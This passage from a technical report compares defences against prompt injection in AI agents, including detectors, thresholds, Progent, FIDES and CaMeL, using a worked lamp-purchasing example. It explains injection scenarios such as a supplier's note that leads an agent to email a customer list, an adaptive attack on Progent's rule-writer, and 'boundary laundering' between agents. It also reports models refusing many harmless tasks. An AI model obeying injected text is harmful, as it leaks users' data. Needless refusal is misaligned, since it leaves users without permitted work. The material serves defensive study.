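In tests by Wen and colleagues, an agent running GPT-4o-mini completed 63.54% of harmless AgentDojo tasks without a defence, 43.33% with PIGuard and 40.64% with ProtectAI's detector. PIGuard thus reduced the number of completed tasks by about a third. Liu's replay suggested an even larger loss, with at least one false alarm in 59.8% of tasks. However, the agent may not need every output that PIGuard flags. For example, it can lose the message "Password updated" and still complete the task, because the password has already changed.

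A false alarm does more damage when the agent depends on a single source. When Chen and colleagues tested BrowseSafe-Guard with a browser agent, the detector flagged 6.93% of clean pages, and the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell by 6.64 percentage points. So nearly every false alarm seems to have made the agent fail a task.

Checking a page with BrowseSafe-Guard takes between 81 and 213 milliseconds on one graphics processor, depending on the page's format. Paul and Nandy's smaller classifier adds 12 milliseconds per message. At the prices Chen and colleagues give, checking a million pages would cost about $180 with BrowseSafe-Guard and at least $18,950 with a frontier model.

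If people review the flagged messages, their time may cost more than the detector. At two minutes per review, BrowseSafe-Guard's flags in the worked example would take about 480 hours to review, and Astra's about 4,800.

A reviewer who approved every message that BrowseSafe-Guard flagged, without reading any of them, would be right 93% of the time, or 99.3% of the time with Astra's flags. Long runs of false alarms thus give a busy reviewer a reason to approve flagged messages without reading them.

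The system's recall is the detector's recall multiplied by the share of flagged injections that the reviewer recognises. If a tired reviewer recognises half, a detector with 98% recall stops only 49% of injections. If the reviewer approves everything, the company pays for a detector that delays messages but stops no injections. These figures are hypothetical and don't measure how reviewers of agent messages behave, but they show that a detector's published recall can't be used for the whole system if a person makes the final decision.

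**Missing verdicts.** A model acting as judge sometimes refuses to give a verdict. In Chen and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 18.23% of clean HTML pages. Its false-positive rate was 6.53% on the pages it classified, but a company that blocked every page without a verdict would block 23.57% of all the clean pages.

### Choosing a threshold

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more injections through. The F1 scores that Chen and colleagues published for BrowseSafe-Guard on Markdown pages imply its recall at the normal threshold and at the stricter one. For a million messages, again assuming that 1 in 1,000 contains an injection:

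| | Normal threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 7.40% | 0.88% |
| Recall | 93.8% | 83.5% |
| Injections missed | 62 | 165 |
| False alarms | about 73,900 | about 8,800 |
| Precision | 1.3% | 8.7% |

With the stricter threshold, the company avoids about 630 false alarms for each additional injection it misses. That will often be worthwhile, even though F1 on the balanced benchmark falls and a company choosing by that score would keep the looser threshold.

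For some detectors, no threshold catches most injections without also flagging many harmless messages. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught nearly three-quarters of the AgentDojo injections, with a 20% false-positive rate. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless outputs, it caught 2.1% of injections. Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% at the same 1% false-positive rate. Shire and Kim tested three of their detectors across the full range of thresholds. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the public security-related prompts, and the best settings still flagged 23–28%.

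A threshold that works for one version of a detector may not work for the next. Shire and Kim trained one of their models five times, changing only the random starting point, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A company should therefore reset the threshold after every update, preferably using its own harmless messages.

### Matching the response to the harm

The right threshold also depends on what an attack could do. Let q be the probability that a flagged message contains an injection, a the cost of holding a harmless message, and h the expected harm of letting an injection through. Holding the message costs (1 − q)a on average, and delivering it costs qh. So the company should hold it if:

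q > a / (a + h)

At BrowseSafe-Guard's precision of 6.8%, this means holding a flagged message if h is more than about 14 times a. For Astra's flags, the threshold is about 148 times a. The value of h includes the chance that the agent obeys the injection, which may be small. Unrevised injections succeeded on only 0.49–4.00% of tasks against the seven agents that Chen and colleagues attacked.

The lamp company could easily justify a two-minute hold to prevent a leak of its customer list, even if the attack had only a 4% chance of working. It probably couldn't justify the same hold if the agent could only look up stock levels. Instead of blocking the quote or ignoring the flag, the company could also deliver the quote but require approval for any email the agent sends during the rest of the task.

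Wen and colleagues' AGENTSYS uses this kind of selective response. A separate worker agent processes each tool result. If the worker requests another tool call that could change or send out data, a language model checks the request against the user's task. Workers can make read-only calls without a check, but the software treats a tool as risky if its effects are unclear. The software removes suspected instructions from the tool result only after the check refuses a call.

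With this design, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 64.36% of harmless tasks, and attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time. When the researchers removed the check and cleaned every tool result, attack success fell to 0.18%, but the agent completed only 50.85% of harmless tasks, about a fifth fewer. The selective design is weaker against harm that needs no risky tool call, such as an injection that persuades the agent to recommend an overpriced lamp.

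## Checking requested actions and data flows against a policy

AGENTSYS uses a language model to judge a risky tool call separately from the text that prompted it. An ordinary program can make this judgement instead if the company has written down what its agent may do.

A detector is meant to establish whether a text contains an injection, while a policy check establishes whether the company's rules permit an action or a flow of data, whatever the text says. The purchasing agent can violate the policy without an injection, for example by mistakenly emailing the customer list to the wrong person. An injection can also succeed without a policy violation, such as when it persuades the agent to recommend the DL-4 over a better lamp.

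### Three rules for the quote

The purchasing company could adopt these rules:

1. **Permitted recipients.** The agent may send email only to addresses at its own company, buyer.example, and at supplier.example.
2. **Permitted data.** The customer list may go only to the company's own staff.
3. **Permitted order.** Once the agent has read text from outside the company, it may not open customer records for the rest of the task.

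Suppose the company has only the first rule, and its detector passes the quote as clean. The model obeys the note and requests the customer list, which the recipient rule doesn't forbid, and the records tool returns it. The model then requests an email to the attacker's address. Before the email tool runs, a program compares that address with the two permitted domains and finds no match. It refuses the call, so the list stays inside the company even though the detector and the model both failed.

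The program never reads the note, so the attacker gains nothing by rewording it. To get past the first rule, the attacker would need a mailbox at one of the two companies, such as a salesperson's hacked account at the supplier. The second rule would still stop the email, and the third would have stopped the attack a step earlier, when the agent asked for the list.

The second and third rules are harder to enforce than the first, which can be checked from the call alone. A program can't reliably recognise the customer list by comparing text, because the model might summarise, translate or encode it. Enforcing the third rule requires a record of what the agent has already read.

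### Allow-lists and schemas

An allow-list permits only what it names. Permission for a whole tool is usually too broad. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which examines one of the designs described below, notes that if a system permits outgoing mail, an injection can still send out sensitive data in a plausible email. The rule therefore has to cover the tool's arguments, which are the values the model passes to it.

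A schema can express such a rule. This one enforces the permitted recipients:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "to": {
      "type": "string",
      "pattern": "^[^@\\s]+@(buyer|supplier)\\.example$"
    },
    "body": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 500}
  },
  "required": ["to", "body"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The final `$` stops the pattern from accepting an address at supplier.example.attacker.example, a domain the attacker could own. The last line stops the model from adding a `bcc` field, which could hold any address. The length limit makes it harder to send the whole customer list in one email, but the schema doesn't otherwise restrict the body.

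Schemas can also restrict what comes back to an agent. In AGENTSYS, before anything reads the tool result, the main agent declares the fields it needs, such as a numeric unit price and pack size. A separate worker agent then fills them in. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a text field can still carry the attacker's words. The declared types also only guide the worker, because the software checks only that its answer is a valid JSON object. A developer who wanted to keep sentences out of the price field would have to check the type as well.

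### Limits that change with the task

A fixed list suits an agent with one narrow job. For a general assistant, an email to Alice may be the whole point of one task and a leak in the next. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a system that gives each task its own rules. A rule allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its arguments:

`allow send_email when { to == "sales@supplier.example" }`

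When the agent requests a call, Progent does the following:

1. It selects the rules for that tool.
2. It tests the "forbid" rules first and blocks the call if one matches.
3. It tests the "allow" rules and runs the call if one matches.
4. It blocks the call if no rule matches.

A blocked call normally returns an error message with the reason, so the agent can try something else.

These four steps don't use a language model, but a model writes the rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside text. For "get a quote for 200 lamps", the rules might allow only messages to the supplier's agent.

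For some tasks, an agent learns what it needs to do only after it has started. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice says. The agent has to open the email to find out that it must summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack. The rule-writing model therefore proposes new rules as results come in, and those results may contain an injection.

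Progent deals with this by comparing the old and new rules. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that the rules P allow. A proposed replacement P′ is a narrowing if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change is an expansion. A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all hold at once, searches for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. If it finds one, the change needs approval; otherwise the change takes effect automatically. An injection may cause the rule-writing model to propose the attacker's address, but it can't enter the rules without approval.

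With GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule-writer, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, the rates were 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. But in these tests the software approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore depended on the rule-writing model rarely proposing a harmful permission, and not on the guarantee against unapproved expansions. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and every expansion, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so this review takes much less work than approving every action.

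*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that an injection in a tool result may lead Progent's update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver can detect this loosening, but not whether the user's task requires it. The approver must decide that, and may be as tired as the person who reviews detector alarms.

### An adaptive test of Progent

The attacks in those benchmarks predate Progent, and fixed attacks had made many detectors look better than they were. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) reported a test with an attack designed for Progent. The attack presented the malicious action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised, so that the rule-writing model would add it to the allowed calls.

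A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, served as both the agent and the rule-writer. The researchers used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, combined them with every injection goal in the suite and ran everything three times. Attack success was:

| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
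| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its polite disguise, meant for the rule-writer, also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. A low success rate could therefore be due to a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They warn that one hand-written attack on one weak model can't establish that Progent resists adaptive attackers. They didn't test attacks optimised by software or attacks that use only permitted tools.

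The numbers are also small. The published rates imply that successful attacks fell from about 13 to 5 in 120 attempts on Slack, but rose from 4 to 8 in 216 on banking. The office tasks don't help the comparison, because the agent ignored those injections even without a defence. The researchers acknowledge that the attack was weak, but they work for a company that builds agent-security tools on the same principle, and the study has not been peer-reviewed.

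In the same test, under the standard attack, the agent completed 45.2% of user tasks without Progent and 27.1% with it, and Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues had found almost no drop in task completion with GPT-4o. A 7-billion-parameter model probably writes worse rules, so a company that uses a smaller model to save money may see more user tasks blocked.

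### Labels that follow the data

Progent checks the arguments of a call but doesn't record where they came from. If the agent passes a paragraph of the customer list to a permitted recipient, the call passes the check. Enforcing the second rule for the quote requires a label that stays with the data.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe such a system, FIDES. Each piece of data has two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read it, and the integrity label says whether it is trusted or, in a more detailed version, who may have written it. When the software combines x and y, it computes the new labels as follows:

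- readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
- writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

If purchasing and sales staff may read the customer list, and purchasing staff and the supplier may read the quote, only purchasing staff may read a text made from both. The possible writers of that text include whoever wrote the lamp note.

Like a cautious provenance record, FIDES gives a model's answer the combined label of everything in the context window. Before a tool call runs, the software can make two checks:

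1. For an action with consequences, the request must have come from a trusted context.
2. For an action that sends data out, every recipient must be among the permitted readers.

The leak fails both checks because the request to email the list arose after the model had read an untrusted note, and the attacker isn't a permitted reader of the list. The first check alone can also distinguish the attack from a sales manager's request to send the same list to a mailing firm, since her request comes from a trusted context.

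The first check would stop an ordinary agent from taking any further consequential action after it read a single quote. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results from the model that plans the task. It stores the quote in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. If the task requires the price, a second model, which has no tools, reads the quote and stores its answer in another variable. The planner can then email that variable's contents to a manager because it chose the recipient in a trusted context, even though the body of the email is untrusted.

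Sometimes the planner has to know something about the text before it can choose a step. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to a narrow type, such as yes or no, before showing it to the planner. An attacker who controls a yes-or-no answer controls only one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction. Costa and colleagues left these narrow types out of their main tests, so the results below don't cover them.

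The researchers tested the agents on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. Without the policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, the researchers counted no successful attacks against either, meaning that no attack violated the policy. AgentDojo's scoring still recorded three successes against FIDES, which the researchers discounted after inspecting them. Across all the agents they tested, the discounted cases included calls that the software had blocked, messages that the policy allowed, and injections that changed only the wording of a text.

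The labelling also made the test easier than real use. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a company has no list of the fields attackers will use. Narisetty and colleagues point out that in the deployable version of FIDES, data counts as trusted if somebody forgets to label it.

Labels also have a known gap. They track data that an agent copies, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's actions. If the purchasing agent orders only when a price is within its secret budget, the supplier learns from an order that the budget is at least that high. Costa and colleagues accept this kind of leak because preventing it would rule out too much ordinary work.

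### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further and writes the whole plan before anything reads untrusted content. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe it, a planning model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a short program in Python. For the lamps, it might write this:

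```python
quote = ask_supplier("Price for 200 desk lamps?")
price = extract(quote, "unit price in euros", float)
if price <= 20:
    send_email(to="manager@buyer.example",
               body=f"Quote: {price} euros each")
else:
    send_email(to="manager@buyer.example",
               body="The quote is over budget.")
```

A second, quarantined model with no tools does the extraction, and the planning model never reads the quote. If the note completely deceives the quarantined model, that model could return a price of 12 or 90 euros and so determine which of the two emails goes out. But no line of the program opens the customer list, and the note can't add one.

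CaMeL can also label values with their sources and permitted readers and check those labels against rules before a tool runs, much as FIDES does. The guarantee depends on the program that tracks the labels. Peters-Gill and colleagues report a flaw that lets a value keep a trusted label even when an untrusted condition determined it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some Python features, such as error handling, make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

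Planning without seeing untrusted data requires a capable model. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. When Wen and colleagues ran CaMeL with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it completed less than half as many harmless tasks as an undefended agent. No attack succeeded against CaMeL in either test.

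### Separate channels between agents

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that when several agents each run it, the protection can disappear between them.

In one demonstration, an orchestrator delegates work to a database agent and a notification agent, all using GPT-5.2. The user wants a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address. The database agent and the orchestrator both treat the result as untrusted, and their plans don't change. The orchestrator then puts the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats the orchestrator as its user, so its planning model treats the whole message as trusted and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

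The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to the next. They also prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted data is vulnerable to it, provided that each agent can do ordinary things such as passing one tool's result to another.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message two parts. If the purchasing agent had a separate email agent, the difference would look like this:

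```python
# Each agent runs CaMeL on its own
email_agent(message=f"Send this quote to the manager: {quote}")

# Multi-CaMeL
email_agent(
    message="Send the manager the text in the variable 'quote'.",
    variables={"quote": quote},
)
```

The email agent's planning model reads only `message`. The software that runs the purchasing agent's program refuses the call if `message` depends on any tool result. Values in `variables` keep their labels, so the email agent can apply the same rules to them. A2A's single `text` field lacks this separation, which works only if every agent in the hierarchy enforces it. The supplier's agent belongs to another company, so the purchasing agent would have to treat that agent's entire reply as data.

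To test the design, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacks and 97 harmless tasks for each model and setting:

| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL / separate CaMeL / multi-CaMeL | Harmless tasks completed: no CaMeL / separate CaMeL / multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 69.1% / 53.6% / 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 86.6% / 73.2% / 66.0% |
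| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% / 0.5% / 0.0% | 78.4% / 38.1% / 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 76.3% / 42.3% / 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 27.8% / 13.4% / 7.2% |
| Average | 12.9% / 0.2% / 0.0% | 67.6% / 44.1% / 35.5% |

Separate CaMeL agents stopped all but about nine of the 4,745 attacks (0.2%), and those nine all used boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped them all. This small difference is weaker support for multi-CaMeL than the argument about how it works. An attacker who knew about boundary laundering would presumably use it more often than the benchmark does.

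Peters-Gill and colleagues call the extra drop in task completion with multi-CaMeL modest. That description fits the strongest models and a second benchmark about industrial equipment, where the drop averaged 3.2 percentage points. In the table above, the drop averages 8.6 points and reaches 13 to 16 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fable 5 scores low in every column because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps having recognised them as part of a security benchmark. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version.

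GPT-5.5 lost about 20 points on the benchmark and gained nothing, since none of the attacks worked on it anyway. But the benchmark used fixed attacks, and the researchers caution against treating the zero success rate as immunity.

None of these tests included rules about recipients or data, so the attack figures measure only the separation of instructions from data. Adding rules could reduce task completion further.

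One of their published runs shows a subtler drawback. The user asked for feedback on two people's websites. Under multi-CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the feedback into its program before any model had read the sites, praising their "clean design" and engaging posts. The injection failed, the messages went out, and the researchers present the task as completed, although the user presumably wanted feedback based on the websites.

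### Harm within the rules

A permitted action can still be harmful. Suppose the purchasing agent may place orders of up to 5,000 euros with approved suppliers, and the note gives a false minimum order of 250 lamps. At 18 euros each, 250 lamps cost 4,500 euros, so the policy allows the order. A rule that fixed the quantity at the 200 in the user's request would block it. Shi and colleagues state that Progent is not meant to prevent such attacks, because the attacks stay within the permissions the task needs.

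CaMeL would take the quantity from the request, but other values have to come from the quote. If the program pays whatever account number the quarantined model finds in the quote, an attacker can substitute another account number without changing any of the program's steps. The company would also need a rule that the agent may pay only accounts already on file.

An injection can cause harm without a tool call. It could make the agent tell its user that the DL-4 has failed a safety test, and the user might then buy a worse lamp. Progent doesn't cover text answers, and Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless by default. Narisetty and colleagues say CaMeL has the same limit. Nothing checks what the user does after reading the false answer. A company could require that answers on important matters draw only on trusted data, but an agent that researches products on the web would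 then have little to report.

The rules can also be wrong. Most attacks on Agent Security Bench that got past Progent did so because the attacker's tool had a name and description much like a legitimate tool's, and the model writing the rules allowed it. Handwritten rules reduced attack success on that benchmark to zero, but the researchers who wrote them knew the benchmark. An employee writing rules for next month's tasks has less information, and may forbid too much or too little.

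### When the instructions are in the content

The hardest cases are legitimate tasks in which outside text is supposed to direct the agent, such as Alice's to-do list. In several of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user likewise asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Under FIDES, reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the software refuses to make the payment. Costa and colleagues describe such failures as intended, and the refusal does follow the policy, but the user's bill is still unpaid.

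A developer can sometimes list the acceptable responses in advance. For a supplier's message, the list might be to confirm the delivery address, forward the message to a person or do nothing. The second model picks one of these, and the planner receives only that choice. The agent can then act on "please confirm the delivery address by Friday", but no option matches "email us your customer list". This approach fails for open-ended requests like Alice's, where nobody can list the possible steps beforehand.

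Otherwise the software has to ask someone. Narisetty and colleagues regard these tasks as the deepest open problem for such defences, since frequent questions tire the user and give an attacker a chance to deceive them. There is no established way to tell in advance which of these tasks an agent can do safely.

### What wrong refusals cost

A wrongly refused action is a false positive, just like a harmless quote that a detector blocks. Costa and colleagues' results show how many tasks this can affect. The figures are the shares of harmless AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed:

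| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

FIDES recovered some of the work that the checks had blocked, but still completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Refusals caused only part of this loss. GPT-4o also sometimes confused variable names, which is why FIDES did worse than the unprotected agent on travel tasks, where the rules blocked little. The stronger o1 model handled variables better and raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%.

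Wen and colleagues' tests allow a comparison with a detector on the same benchmark and model, GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.54% | 30.66% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 43.33% | 0.85% |
| Progent | 63.42% | 7.17% |
| CaMeL | 29.97% | 0.00% |

On these figures, PIGuard looks like a reasonable compromise between Progent and CaMeL, but only against fixed attacks. Its protection largely vanished when He and colleagues let the attacker adapt. CaMeL can't fail in the same way, because rewording the note doesn't add a step to a finished program. Progent's 7.17% is well above the 1.0% its developers measured with GPT-4o, again probably because of the weaker rule-writer. Wen and colleagues ran the comparison to show the merits of their own system, so their settings may not have suited the others perfectly.

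Refusals under a fixed rule are at least easier to predict than a detector's false alarms. If the lamp supplier moves to a new domain, the recipient rule will block every email to that domain until somebody edits the list. That person shouldn't rely on an email announcing the change, since an attacker could send the same announcement.
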